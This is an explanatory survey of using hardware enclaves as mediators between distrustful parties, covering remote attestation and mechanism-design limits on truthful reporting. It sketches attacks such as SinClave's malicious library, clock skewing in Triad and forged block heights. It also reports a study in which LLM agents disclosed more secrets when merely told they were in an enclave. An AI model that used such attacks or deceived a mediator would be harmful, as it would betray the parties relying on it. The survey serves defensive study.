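# Verifying the truth of private inputs disclosed to an enclave mediator

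## What does an enclave prove, and what can it not know?

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter the program running inside it. Chip makers such as Intel and AMD sell the technology largely to customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want the company to see their data. Two parties who distrust each other can also use an enclave. They agree on a program, each gives it some secrets, and it releases only the result it computes from them. The program then acts as what game theorists call a mediator, a neutral go-between that receives private reports from the parties and recommends or carries out an outcome.

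What a party tells the mediator about its private information can be false. The hardware will keep the information secret and run the agreed code on it whether or not it is true. Cryptographers, hardware engineers and economists have each worked on part of the problem of how to stop parties from deceiving a mediator that nobody can bribe or spy on.

Suppose a small company has trained an AI model and wants to sell it to a larger one. If it shows the buyer the model, the buyer may copy it without paying. If it refuses, the buyer has no reason to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes a solution. Both companies send AI agents into an enclave, which takes in each side's private input, passes messages between the agents and outputs only their final actions. If the agents don't reach a deal, the program deletes what they said. This protects the seller from theft, but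 when the seller's agent tells the enclave that the model is good, the buyer's agent must decide whether to pay based only on the word of a party that profits from being believed.

### How remote attestation works

Before either company sends anything, it will want proof that the enclave exists and runs the right program. Remote attestation provides this proof as a statement, signed with a key built into the chip, that identifies the code running in the enclave.

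Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, go through the procedure for AMD's server chips, where the enclave is a whole virtual machine (a software computer running on a physical one). A small security processor, on the same silicon as the main cores but separate from them, handles the loading of the machine's starting memory, one page at a time. For each page it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that comes out different if even one byte of the data differs. The hashes form a chain. After page *i* the running value is

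*d*ᵢ = H(*d*ᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

where H is a standard hash function, SHA-384. Every value takes in the one before it, so loading the same pages in another order, or at other addresses, also changes the result. The last value in the chain is the enclave's measurement.

The program inside the enclave then asks the security processor for a report. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the versions of the chip's firmware, and 64 bytes that the program can fill as it likes. The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets fused into that one chip at the factory. The program can use the 64 bytes for a hash covering its own encryption key and a random number that the other party has just chosen. The random number lets the other party rule out an old report, and the encryption key lets it encrypt its secrets so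 that only the attested program can decrypt them.

The other party then follows AMD's certificates from the root key down to the individual chip's key, checks that AMD has not revoked that key, verifies the report's signature, and compares the measurement with the one it expected. It sends its secrets only if every check passes. This assumes that AMD's keys are safe and that whoever houses the machine does not attack it physically, but researchers have forged reports on one older generation of chips.

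To check an enclave's measurement, a user needs an expected measurement to compare it with. If the program's source code is public and compiles to exactly the same bytes every time, anyone can rebuild it and compute the hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that without such reproducible builds, a user learns that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software. Publishing the source is a problem when the code is a trade secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running an automated audit of the source inside an enclave and binding the findings to the hash, so that an outsider can learn that the code passed without seeing it. The prototype runs a security scanner over a Python script.

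*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how remote attestation systems fit together, defines evidence as information that a machine produces about itself. This limits what attestation can verify, because a party's claim is usually about something other than the machine and its code.

### Four properties

Before the buyer can rely on what comes out of the enclave, four things have to hold:

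1. The code is the agreed code.
2. The inputs stay secret.
3. The inputs arrived unaltered.
4. The inputs are true.

Attestation checks a hash of the program at launch, which does not cover files it opens later or libraries it loads. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on Intel's SGX enclaves that exploits this gap. The attacker starts a genuine Python interpreter, which passes attestation, but configures it to load a malicious library. The library then goes through attestation with the customer and collects the secrets meant for the real application. The paper's fix makes the verifier check the configuration and file system as well.

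A program with the right hash can still be harmful. Attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) puts it, so somebody still has to read the code. In practice people compromise on this. Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on safety prompts that had to be kept secret from Google. Rewriting the model's software to use only open components was too much work, so part of the code could not be inspected. The outside evaluator, the research institute AVERI, knew this and went ahead. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation, so the proof depended on one of the two interested parties.

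Encrypted memory hides the data from the machine's owner. Attestation supports this secrecy by letting a party confirm, before it sends its secrets, that the encryption is on and that the program receiving them is one it has approved. A valid attestation doesn't show that the program will keep the data secret, since a program written to send every input to a competitor could also have one.

When the parties are AI agents built on language models, they cannot sense where they are running and depend on whatever their context contains. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten models as sellers of an invention and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described the agent as outside an enclave and 0.45 when it described the agent as inside one. Adding a successful attestation raised the average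 only to 0.47, and three of the ten models disclosed less after seeing it. A failed attestation cut the average to 0.09. The attestations were simulated and newer models have since appeared, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the unverified claim of being in an enclave raised disclosure more than the successful attestation did, which is a reason to have ordinary software verify the attestation before the agent says anything.

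Intact delivery depends mostly on encrypted channels, and it is the property that people most readily mistake for truth. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) describes an enclave that collects a record of typing as evidence that a person wrote a text. An authenticated channel prevents a cheat who controls the writing application from changing keystrokes on their way to the enclave, but not from sending made-up ones. A hardware input path can verify that the keystrokes came from a physical device, but someone could still type out another person's essay.

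Attestation does not show whether an input is true. In the formal model of Pass, Shi and Tramèr, from *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, the processor receives a program and some inputs, computes outp = prog(inp), and signs the pair (prog, outp). The signature shows that this program produced this output, but the model does not cover where the input came from. Pass and colleagues warn that an enclave falls short of a perfect trusted third party in several technical respects, but even a perfect one would have the same problem, since it too would compute on whatever it received. Trask and colleagues retell the standard example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances. Both check the attestation and type in a number, and the enclave outputs which number is larger and erases everything. Either millionaire can win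 by overstating their balance.

### Recording what went in

Could the enclave attest to its inputs as well as its code? Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security symposium, do this under the name of external-input attestation. Their worry is a malicious host that slips crafted data into an enclave to hijack the program after it has passed attestation. A component with higher privileges than the application therefore intercepts each input, hashes it, and only then hands it on. The hashes form a chain much like the one for the code:

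*E*ᵢ = H(*E*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th input. The user keeps a copy of everything she sent, computes the same chain at home and compares the final values. If they match, and the program started in the right state, then no malicious input from the host got in. The scheme is cheap in the right setting: training a language model of 124 million parameters under it carried an overhead of 0.47 percent.

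The verifier must know every input, which is a problem for a mediator. Huang and colleagues restrict the system to public data, to single users checking their own data, and to groups willing to share theirs. The buyer of an AI model fits none of these cases, because the enclave hides the seller's inputs from the buyer. A designer could keep a separate chain for each party, so that each could check its own messages. Suppose the seller sends the words "the model is good", the enclave hashes them, and the seller's own calculation gives the same hash. The match shows that the program received the claim exactly as the seller made it, but the claim could still be false.

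Such a record is still useful because the seller cannot deny having made the claim if it later comes to light. This helps only where somebody can eventually find out the truth and penalize the seller for a false claim.

### Inputs from the host machine

Besides the parties' inputs, the enclave receives disk contents, network traffic and often the time of day through the host, whose owner may have an interest in the outcome. The enclave can check some of what the host supplies. On AMD's chips, for instance, it can compare the processor features the host reports with a page fixed at launch. Asad and colleagues note that input from devices generally can't be validated directly, because the device is the only source of the right answer.

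A deal may depend on a deadline, but an enclave may have no reliable way to tell the time. In Intel's SGX the clock lies outside the protected area, and Intel's function for trusted time has been deprecated since 2020. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) analyzes Triad, a protocol in which several enclaves keep a common clock. The owner of one machine can make its enclave's clock run fast by delaying selected messages while the enclave calibrates against a time server. Enclaves on honest machines accept any timestamp later than their own, so they jump ahead too and pass the error on. A host that wants the buyer's offer to lapse could therefore make the deadline come early. Newer designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect the processor's time counter even from a malicious host, but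 the counter measures only elapsed time, so the calendar date still has to come from outside. Pass and colleagues also proved that without trusted clocks, secure processors cannot in general guarantee that either both parties get their results or neither does.

Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes run shared programs inside enclaves, had a similar problem with block height, the count of blocks that a blockchain uses as a clock. Suppose a program stores a secret and releases it at a certain height. The early design did not authenticate the height, so a node's owner could give the enclave a number far in the future and read the secret. The rest of the network would have rejected the false height, but the owner would already have seen the secret. The enclave now keeps a list of the network's validators, the parties that approve blocks. It runs a program only for a transaction in a block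 that a majority of them signed, according to *Enhancing Robustness of Current Validator Set in Secret Node Enclave*, a post on the project's forum. The owner can no longer invent blocks but can still withhold recent ones, which leaves the enclave with an outdated block height.

### Four kinds of claim

The repair worked because parties other than the host had signed a record of the block. Whether a mediator can get a similarly signed record depends on what the claim is about.

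An enclave can check claims about facts that someone else has recorded, such as a bank balance, a company's revenue as filed with the tax office, or a clinical trial's registration date. It can get the record from whoever keeps it, or accept a copy signed by the keeper, and either would expose a millionaire who added a zero to their balance. This establishes the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether anyone altered it on the way, but the record itself may be wrong or incomplete.

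Other claims concern an object that a party can hand over, such as a program, a dataset or a trained model. The mediator can examine the object itself instead of relying on the party's word. In the Gemini test, the model's weights went into the enclave along with the secret prompts, and the evaluators judged the model's actual answers. The seller's claim that its model is good can be checked in the same way, at least once the two sides have agreed on a test of "good", so the buyer is in a better position than it first seemed.

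Claims about the physical world are harder to verify. An enclave cannot observe directly whether a warehouse is full or a machine works, but it can check indirectly, using sensor readings or an inspector's signed statement. Even if a temperature sensor's signature can't be forged, the sensor will still report a warm room if someone holds a lighter to it.

The last kind of claim concerns preferences and intentions, such as the most the buyer would pay or whether the seller plans to keep maintaining the model after the sale. The enclave has no record to fetch and no object to test for these, so the mediator cannot check the claim when a party makes it, though the party's later conduct may reveal a false promise. The mediator can only choose rules that give the party no reason to lie, or settle for an agreement that does not depend on the claim.

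## What can a mediator achieve if lying to it costs nothing?

Economists studied this question decades before enclaves existed. They assumed a mediator that works perfectly except that it cannot check what the parties tell it. An enclave that cannot check its inputs can do no better, so the limits they found apply to enclaves too.

### Honesty and obedience

In the standard model, each party has a type, which is the private information about it that matters to the outcome, such as the quality of the AI model it wants to sell. Each party confidentially reports its type to the mediator. The mediator then uses a rule that everyone knows, and that may involve randomness, to privately recommend an action to each party. The parties are free to ignore these recommendations.

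Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges showed in the 1980s how to describe the stable outcomes of such a process, which economists call communication equilibria. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) defines one as a Nash equilibrium of the game with the mediator added. No party can gain by changing its behavior while the others keep to theirs, even though it can send the mediator "false or empty messages".

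Write *t*ᵢ for party *i*'s true type, *t*₋ᵢ for the other parties' types, and μ(*a* | *t*) for the probability that the mediator recommends the actions *a* after the reports *t*. The rule μ is a communication equilibrium if

Σ *p*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) μ(*a* | *t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(*a*, *t*) ≥ Σ *p*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) μ(*a* | *s*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(δ(*a*ᵢ), *a*₋ᵢ, *t*)

for every party, every true type *t*ᵢ, every report *s*ᵢ it might send instead, and every plan δ for replacing the recommended action with another. Here *p* is the party's belief about the others, *u*ᵢ is its payoff, and the sums run over *a* and *t*₋ᵢ. The left side is what the party expects from being honest and obedient, and the right side is what it expects from claiming *s*ᵢ and then following δ.

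Setting *s*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ gives the obedience constraint, which requires that a party that reported honestly want to follow the recommendation. If δ leaves every recommendation unchanged, the inequality reduces to the truth-telling constraint. The inequality also covers a party that lies and then disobeys, which Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, call a double deviation. An arrangement that meets all these conditions is incentive compatible. The mediator's rule can respond only to the reports, while the payoffs depend on the true types, so the recommendations themselves have to make honesty worthwhile.

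By the revelation principle, no procedure can achieve more than a mediator that asks each party for its true type and gives it no reason to lie. This holds even for a procedure in which the parties' agents trade offers and question each other for hours. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), proves this in a paragraph. For any equilibrium of any procedure, including one in which parties lie, we can build a mediator that asks each party for its true type and works out what a party of that type would have said, true or false. The mediator feeds those statements into the original procedure, works out how each party would have reacted to the result, and recommends that reaction. The outcome is the same as before. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained by departing from its strategy in the original procedure, which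 contradicts the assumption that the parties were in equilibrium.

A designer can therefore find the best outcome that any program in the enclave could achieve by searching only the rules under which honesty and obedience are the parties' best choices. Zhang and Sandholm proved that a computer can find the best such rule in polynomial time, even for games with many steps.

The principle assumes that parties lie whenever they benefit from it and expect others to do the same. Agents built on language models may be more honest or more gullible than that, which could matter a good deal. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) mentions a model in which lying is costly or some listeners are credulous, and full honesty can be an equilibrium if the private information has no upper bound. But a company that stands to earn millions from a lie can instruct its agent to lie.

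### How far interests diverge

Even when lying carries no penalty, a mediator can rely on the parties' inputs if their interests align. For example, two companies that want to know whether their programs will work together have no reason to lie, because a wrong answer hurts both. Lying does damage only when the parties' interests conflict, and it does more damage as the conflict grows.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies communication between an expert and a decision-maker whose interests partly conflict. In the version that most later work uses, the expert knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the decision-maker wants to choose an action equal to that number. The expert wants the action to exceed that number by a fixed bias *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal.

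With *b* = 0.1, if the decision-maker believed exact numbers, the expert would add 0.1 to the truth, the decision-maker would learn to subtract it, and exact numbers would stop meaning anything. A coarse report can still be credible. The expert reveals only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the decision-maker responds with the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who has seen exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Experts with lower numbers prefer the lower action and those with higher numbers prefer the higher one, so nobody wants to lie. No finer division is stable at this bias, and once *b* reaches 0.25 the expert's report conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under quite general conditions, the expert reveals only which interval the number lies in, and that the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences move closer together.

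*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) puts a mediator between the expert and the decision-maker. When the expert's bias is below 1/8, the two can do as well without the mediator by talking directly over two rounds. Between 1/8 and 1/2, the best mediator does better than any direct conversation of limited length. Above 1/2, even with the best mediator, the decision-maker does no better than by choosing without hearing from the expert.

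When the mediator helps, it does so by adding noise. Goltsman and colleagues point out that a mediator who merely relays or censors a single expert's messages doesn't help, since the expert could do that alone. Blume and colleagues retell an example of Myerson's in which one party can communicate only by a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two possible situations. When no pigeon arrives, the listener can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt makes honest communication possible, which it would not be with a reliable messenger.

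An enclave can supply such noise if the agreed program makes the random draws and the parties cannot repeat them. A seller who could restart the enclave until the draw was favorable would change the odds that were meant to keep the seller honest.

### Selling a model of unknown quality

In the earlier example, a small company wants to sell an AI model. Suppose the model is equally likely to be good or poor, only the seller knows which, and the mediator cannot test it. A good model is worth 100 to the buyer and 60 to the seller, who could keep using it. A poor one is worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. If everyone knew the quality, every model would be sold, for a gain of 40 on a good one and 10 on a poor one, or 25 on average.

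Suppose the parties trade without a mediator, at a single posted price. At 60 or more, both kinds of seller would sell, but the buyer would refuse because the average model is worth only 55 to them. Below 60, the owner of a good model keeps it. Only poor models sell, at 10 or less, and the expected gain is half of 10, or 5.

A confidential mediator can reach 15 with the following rule:

| Seller's report | Sale at 60 | Sale at 10 | No sale |
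|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Poor | 40% | 60% | 0% |

In 100 such cases, the mediator recommends a sale at 60 for 25 good models and 20 poor ones. The average value of those models to the buyer is (25 × 100 + 20 × 10) / 45 = 60, so the buyer is just willing to pay that price. When the mediator recommends a price of 10, the buyer knows the model is poor and pays exactly what it is worth.

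The owner of a good model breaks even by being honest, because it values the model at 60 and sells it for 60. If it claimed the model was poor, the sale price would be either 60, at which it would again break even, or 10, which it would refuse. The owner of a poor model expects 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30 from honesty and 0.5 × 60 = 30 from claiming the model is good. Neither owner gains by lying. The expected gain from trade is ½ × ½ × 40 from good models plus ½ × 10 from poor ones, for a total of 15.

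No other rule does better. Let *x* and *y* be the chances that a good and a poor model sell, and let *m* and *n* be the seller's average receipts after each report, counting zero when there is no sale. Three conditions must hold:

- *m* ≥ 60*x*, or the owner of a good model would stay away.
- *n* ≥ *m*, or the owner of a poor model would claim to have a good one.
- 100*x* + 10*y* ≥ *m* + *n*, or the buyer would lose money on average.

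Combining these inequalities gives 100*x* + 10*y* ≥ *m* + *n* ≥ 2*m* ≥ 120*x*. So 20*x* ≤ 10*y*, and since *y* cannot exceed 1, *x* cannot exceed one half. The expected gain, ½(40*x* + 10*y*), is therefore at most ½(20 + 10) = 15. Selling every model would give 25, so at least 10 is lost on good models that stay unsold.

Reaching 15 requires all of these conditions to hold with equality, which also determines who gets the money. The buyer and the owner of a good model break even, and the owner of a poor model takes the entire gain. The owner of a poor model must receive 30 on average because it could get 30 by lying.

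### What confidentiality buys

In this example, the mediator can achieve more by keeping the seller's report secret. If it passed the report on, the buyer would never pay more than 10 for a model reported as poor, so the owner of a poor model could earn at most 10 by reporting honestly. To keep that owner from claiming to have a good model, the mediator would have to let good models sell only one time in six, because 60 × 1/6 = 10. The largest possible gain would drop from 15 to 8⅓. Shimer and Werning, in *Efficiency and Information Transmission in Bilateral Trading*, find the same need for concealment more generally. When one trader's information affects what the asset is worth to the other, and either can walk away after learning the price, the best arrangement may have to hide what the traders know.

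However, the proof that 15 is the maximum already assumes perfect secrecy, so stronger encryption or a chip with no leaks would not change any of the three conditions. A real enclave that leaks can fall short of 15, and reducing the leaks can raise it to 15 at most.

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) reach a similar result for two countries disputing a territory. Each is privately strong or weak, and war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Their mediator sometimes proposes an equal split even when one side is weak, so a strong country that receives this proposal cannot tell whether its opponent is weak. A weak country therefore loses less by admitting weakness to the mediator than by admitting it to the enemy, and the mediator needs a smaller threat of war to keep both sides honest. When both claim to be strong, the mediator must still sometimes give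 up and let them fight, because otherwise every weak country would claim strength. This threat is unnecessary only when strong countries are so common that neither side expects to gain more from fighting than from an equal split.

Unlike a human diplomat, an enclave can hold the money and the goods and enforce the deal, but this helps only in some settings. In the model of Hörner and colleagues it adds nothing, since a mediator who can only make proposals prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who can impose a settlement. It would not help in the sale of the AI model either, because the proof required only that the buyer break even on average, which is the least a buyer would want before agreeing to binding rules. Enforcement does help in Crawford and Sobel's setting, where Blume and colleagues note that the decision-maker can do strictly better by letting an arbitrator decide. The decision-maker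 then has to commit to accepting decisions that it would want to change after learning the expert's report.

A mediator that recommends no sale may be unable to stop the parties from negotiating further. In the sale example, the mediator recommends no sale only when the seller has reported a good model, so a buyer who hears "no sale" learns that the model is worth 100 to it and that the seller would take 60. Both would then like to reopen talks. If the owner of a poor model foresees this, claiming a good model becomes more attractive and the rule stops working. In his lecture, Myerson avoids a similar problem by assuming that the traders follow the mediator's recommendation. He suggests that a fuller analysis could justify this assumption, because anyone who made a new offer would reveal weakness and soon have to concede everything. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may be no better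 than direct talk if the mediator's commitment to quit is hard to enforce. Attested code can guarantee that the enclave itself stops and deletes its data, but it cannot prevent the two companies from resuming talks without it.

In theory, two parties can replace the mediator by talking directly. *Implementation of communication equilibria by correlated cheap talk* (Forges and Vida, 2013) shows that they can reach essentially every communication equilibrium of a finite game this way, provided they start with suitably correlated random signals and put no fixed limit on the length of the conversation. The enclave adds convenience here by replacing that long conversation with a single report and a single answer.

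### Haggling over price

The quality of a model matters to both sides, but parties also lie about facts that matter only to themselves, such as the highest price they would pay. Myerson's lecture gives an example in which an object is worth 0 or 80 to its owner and 20 or 100 to a possible buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose the mediator recommends a sale whenever the buyer reports the higher value, at a price halfway between the two reports. This seemingly fair rule gives a seller with a value of 0 a reason to lie. If it reports honestly, it sells at 10 or 50, for an average of 30. If it claims 80, it sells only half the time, but at a price of 90, for an average of 45.

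Under the best rule that treats both sides alike, a sale goes through only five times in six when exactly one party is eager to trade, and the price leaves the reluctant party with no gain. In one case out of twelve overall, the parties miss a deal that would have benefited both.

The rule also works only if neither party sees the other's report before making its own. A seller with a value of 0 who had seen the buyer's report of 100 would expect about 67 (5/6 × 80) from lying but only 50 from reporting honestly. Hiding each party's input until both have reported protects the rule, but one deal in twelve is still missed.

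Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this kind of loss is general. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know their own value for an object, the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a range. If the two ranges overlap, no procedure can meet all of these conditions at once:

- It is incentive compatible.
- No party expects to lose by taking part.
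- It needs no money from outside.
- The object always ends up with whoever values it more.

When the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best possible rule allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This blocks 7 out of every 16 worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84 percent of the possible gain. For every worthwhile trade to happen, an outsider would have to subsidize the parties by 1/6 on average, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

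A simple procedure reaches this limit. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium neither side is honest. A seller with value *v* asks for ⅔*v* + ¼, and a buyer with value *v* offers ⅔*v* + 1/12. By the revelation principle, no negotiation inside an enclave, however elaborate, can give these parties a larger expected gain.

The theorem has exceptions, and Myerson and Satterthwaite give one. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 achieves every worthwhile trade. This works because no values lie in between, and the exception disappears if even a small probability is spread across both full ranges. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility also depends on how the parties value money. Efficient trade becomes possible if there is enough risk aversion,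 or if a party's wealth has a large enough effect on what it will pay. A mediator for small firms staking much of their wealth on one deal might therefore do better than the theorem suggests. Large companies making routine purchases are closer to its assumptions.

### What recent theory adds

Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study how much a mediator loses by being unable to check a report. The informed party in their model wants the same thing whatever the truth is, like a seller who wants as many sales as possible. Such a seller will report truthfully only if its earnings are uncorrelated with what the buyers come to believe. Otherwise, it would always make the report that tends to produce the more profitable belief.

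In their example, a platform offers software at a fixed price to three buyers, two general users and one specialist. The seller knows which group the software suits. Each buyer will pay if the chance that it suits them is at least one third, and the chance that it suits specialists is one in six. By talking to the buyers directly, the seller can sell two copies. A platform that could check the software for itself could raise this to 2.5 copies on average by wording its announcements so that sometimes all three buyers think the software is worth the price.

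A platform that relies on the seller's report achieves 2.25. In 37.5 percent of the cases where the seller reports specialist software, this platform must announce plainly that general users should not buy it, and then only one copy sells. Without these poor results, the seller would report specialist software every time. Corrao and Dai prove that, in this class of problems, a platform that doesn't check the facts does strictly worse than one that does whenever the platform that checks would beat direct talk.

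Dai and Merotto consider parties who all hold secrets and all act on what they learn. Their main example is competing firms that set prices, and they mention RealPage, whose software used private data from rival landlords to recommend rents. Each firm would profit if its rivals charged more. When the firms' secrets are their costs, the mediator cannot help them, because no rule that keeps them honest changes the outcome, whatever the distribution of costs. A firm with high costs wants to charge a high price itself but gains less than others do from its rivals' high prices, because it earns less on each sale. Its rivals would therefore not choose the prices that would reward honest reports.

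When the firms' secrets are about demand, a mediator can help them only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. The mediator encourages honesty by sometimes telling the firms when all of them have reported low demand. A firm that reports low demand gets this information in exchange for facing lower prices from its rivals. No firm ends up worse off than without the mediator, but customers pay higher prices. Even when mediation helps, the firms' total profit stays strictly below what they could reach if the mediator knew their secrets without having to ask.

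### Programs that can bind themselves

AI agents might be able to make promises that people cannot. Two programs can read each other's code, and one can be written to cooperate only if the other is written to do the same. An enclave could make such commitments believable by attesting to both programs. This overcomes some failures of cooperation in games without secrets, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal.

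A mediator that parties can lie to at no cost doesn't remove the problem of private information. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, let the parties make conditional commitments after learning their types, and worked out every equilibrium payoff they could achieve. The payoffs must be feasible, each party must expect at least as much as it could secure if the others set out to punish it, and the payoffs must be incentive compatible. Incentive compatibility is still needed because the threat of punishment deters a party from submitting the wrong program, which the others can see, but not from giving the right program a false type, which they can't detect.

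*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) changes one assumption in Forges's model by letting each party's program also disclose that party's type verifiably, conditional on what the other programs do. Outcomes then no longer have to be incentive compatible, so the parties can reach efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would otherwise rule out.

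## What changes when true claims can be proved?

The limits described so far all arise because a party of any type can send the mediator any message. For example, the owner of a poor AI model can say that it is good. Suppose instead that only the owner of a good model can send a certain message, such as a certificate that an examiner issues only to models that pass a test. Economists call such a message hard evidence.

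Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Mediated Disclosure*, define it through the messages available to each type. Write *M*(θ) for the set of messages that a party of type θ is able to send. Each message *m* then has a set of possible senders:

*E*ₘ = {θ : *m* ∈ *M*(θ)}

A listener who receives *m* can conclude that the sender's type is in *E*ₘ, even if the sender is dishonest. If *E*ₘ contains every type, the message proves nothing, as is true of every message in ordinary talk. If *E*ₘ leaves out at least one type, the message is informative. If it contains only one type, the message is exclusive to that type and identifies it. Every type can also choose to disclose nothing.

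*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) treats a verifiable message as a set of possibilities that must include the true one. A party can therefore be vague but cannot make a false claim. The owner of a model that scores 83 on a test could prove that it scores above 80, or only that it scores above 50, but not that it scores above 90.

### Why silence gives a seller away

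In the earlier sale of an AI model, proof of quality raises the largest possible gain from 15 to the full 25, because owners of poor models can no longer claim to have good ones.

Often the parties don't need a mediator. Suppose four equally common kinds of model are worth 10, 40, 70 and 100 to a buyer. Their owners have no other use for them, and the buyer pays whatever it expects a model to be worth. If nobody proved anything, the buyer would pay the average, 55. The owners of models worth 70 and 100 can get more by proving their models' value, so they do. The buyer then knows that a seller who offers no proof has a model worth 10 or 40, and offers 25. The owner of a model worth 40 now has a reason to prove its value too, and once they do, the buyer knows that any seller who still offers no proof has a model worth 10.

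Economists call this unraveling, and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) traces it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The result is strong because nobody has to force the sellers to disclose anything. It works here because every seller wants the buyer to think its model is better than it is, so the buyer can safely assume the worst of a silent seller. If one type of seller wants to pass for a second, and the second wants to pass for the first, the buyer may have no worst case to assume. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a theorem that guarantees full disclosure when no such cycle exists.

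### Where unraveling stops

The buyer may not know whether a silent seller has any proof to show, a problem that Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985. Suppose that half the owners of each kind of model have no certificate. Out of eight typical sellers, four have nothing to show, and two more are hiding certificates for models worth 10 and 40. The six silent sellers have models worth 45 on average, so the buyer pays them that much. The two who are hiding certificates would get less by showing them, so they stay silent. An owner without a certificate also gets 45, even if the model is worth 100.

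A company that sells certificates may want this doubt to exist. In the model in *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022), the certifier profits most when some sellers learn their quality and others don't, so the market learns only part of the truth. A regulator who wanted as much transparency as possible would choose a less precise certificate.

Proof can also cost too much. If a certificate costs 20 in the example with four kinds of model, the owners of models worth 10 and 40 can both stay silent and sell at 25, since proving a value of 40 would leave only 20. (There is a second stable outcome. If the buyer expects the owner of a model worth 40 to prove it, silence earns only 10 and the certificate is worth buying.)

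Free certification can leave the receiver worse off, however. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) separates the cost of gathering evidence from the cost of certifying it. When gathering is costly and certification is free, the sender gathers no evidence and has its lack of evidence certified, because a sender who will have to show whatever it finds gains nothing on average from looking. The receiver is better off if certification costs something, but not so much that the sender gives up on evidence altogether.

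Parties sometimes choose not to prove their private information, even when they could do so for free and everyone knows they could. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins. Each firm could prove how much it values the prize, but in one equilibrium neither does. Both would expect to do better if the firm with the higher value won with a tiny bid and the other bid nothing, but they can't agree to this without knowing whose value is higher.

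### A mediator that can ask for proof

Forges and Koessler (2003), in *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types*, added hard evidence to games with a mediator by letting the set of reports available to each party depend on the truth. The resulting outcomes are now known as certification equilibria. In a communication equilibrium, a party must not gain from any false report, but in a certification equilibrium this inequality has to hold only for the false reports the party is able to make. Each lie that a party cannot tell therefore removes a constraint on the mediator. If nobody can prove anything, all the constraints apply and the certification equilibria are the same as the communication equilibria.

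Zhang and Sandholm assume that a party can always tell the truth or say nothing. When those are its only choices, finding the best rule for the mediator becomes much easier, because the calculation grows almost in proportion to the size of the game. When some lies remain possible, their method also requires that any type that can pretend to be another can send every message the other could send.

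A test that allows some exaggeration can violate this condition. Suppose the owner of a model worth 40 can pass it off as worth 70, and the owner of a model worth 10 can pass it off as worth 40 but not as 70. The mediator is meant to give a bonus to the owners of models worth 40 or 70, but not to the owner of a model worth 10. If it pays the bonus for a report of 40, the owner of the model worth 10 will claim 40. If it pays only for a report of 70, the owner of the model worth 40 exaggerates and collects the bonus, while the owner of the model worth 10 cannot. The bonus therefore goes to the right owners only if the rule rewards a lie. When proof is partial, a designer who considers only rules under which owners do best by reporting honestly can miss the best rule.

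*Multistage communication with and without verifiable types* (Koessler and Forges, 2008) shows that several rounds of two-way talk can lead to new outcomes even when the parties can verify each other's types.

### Passing on advice instead of the proof

Whitmeyer and Zhang ask what a mediator adds when evidence exists. In their model, the mediator first publicly commits to a rule, possibly random, for turning messages into signals. The sender then learns its type θ and submits one of the messages in *M*(θ). The receiver sees the signal but not the message, and chooses an action that affects both the sender and itself.

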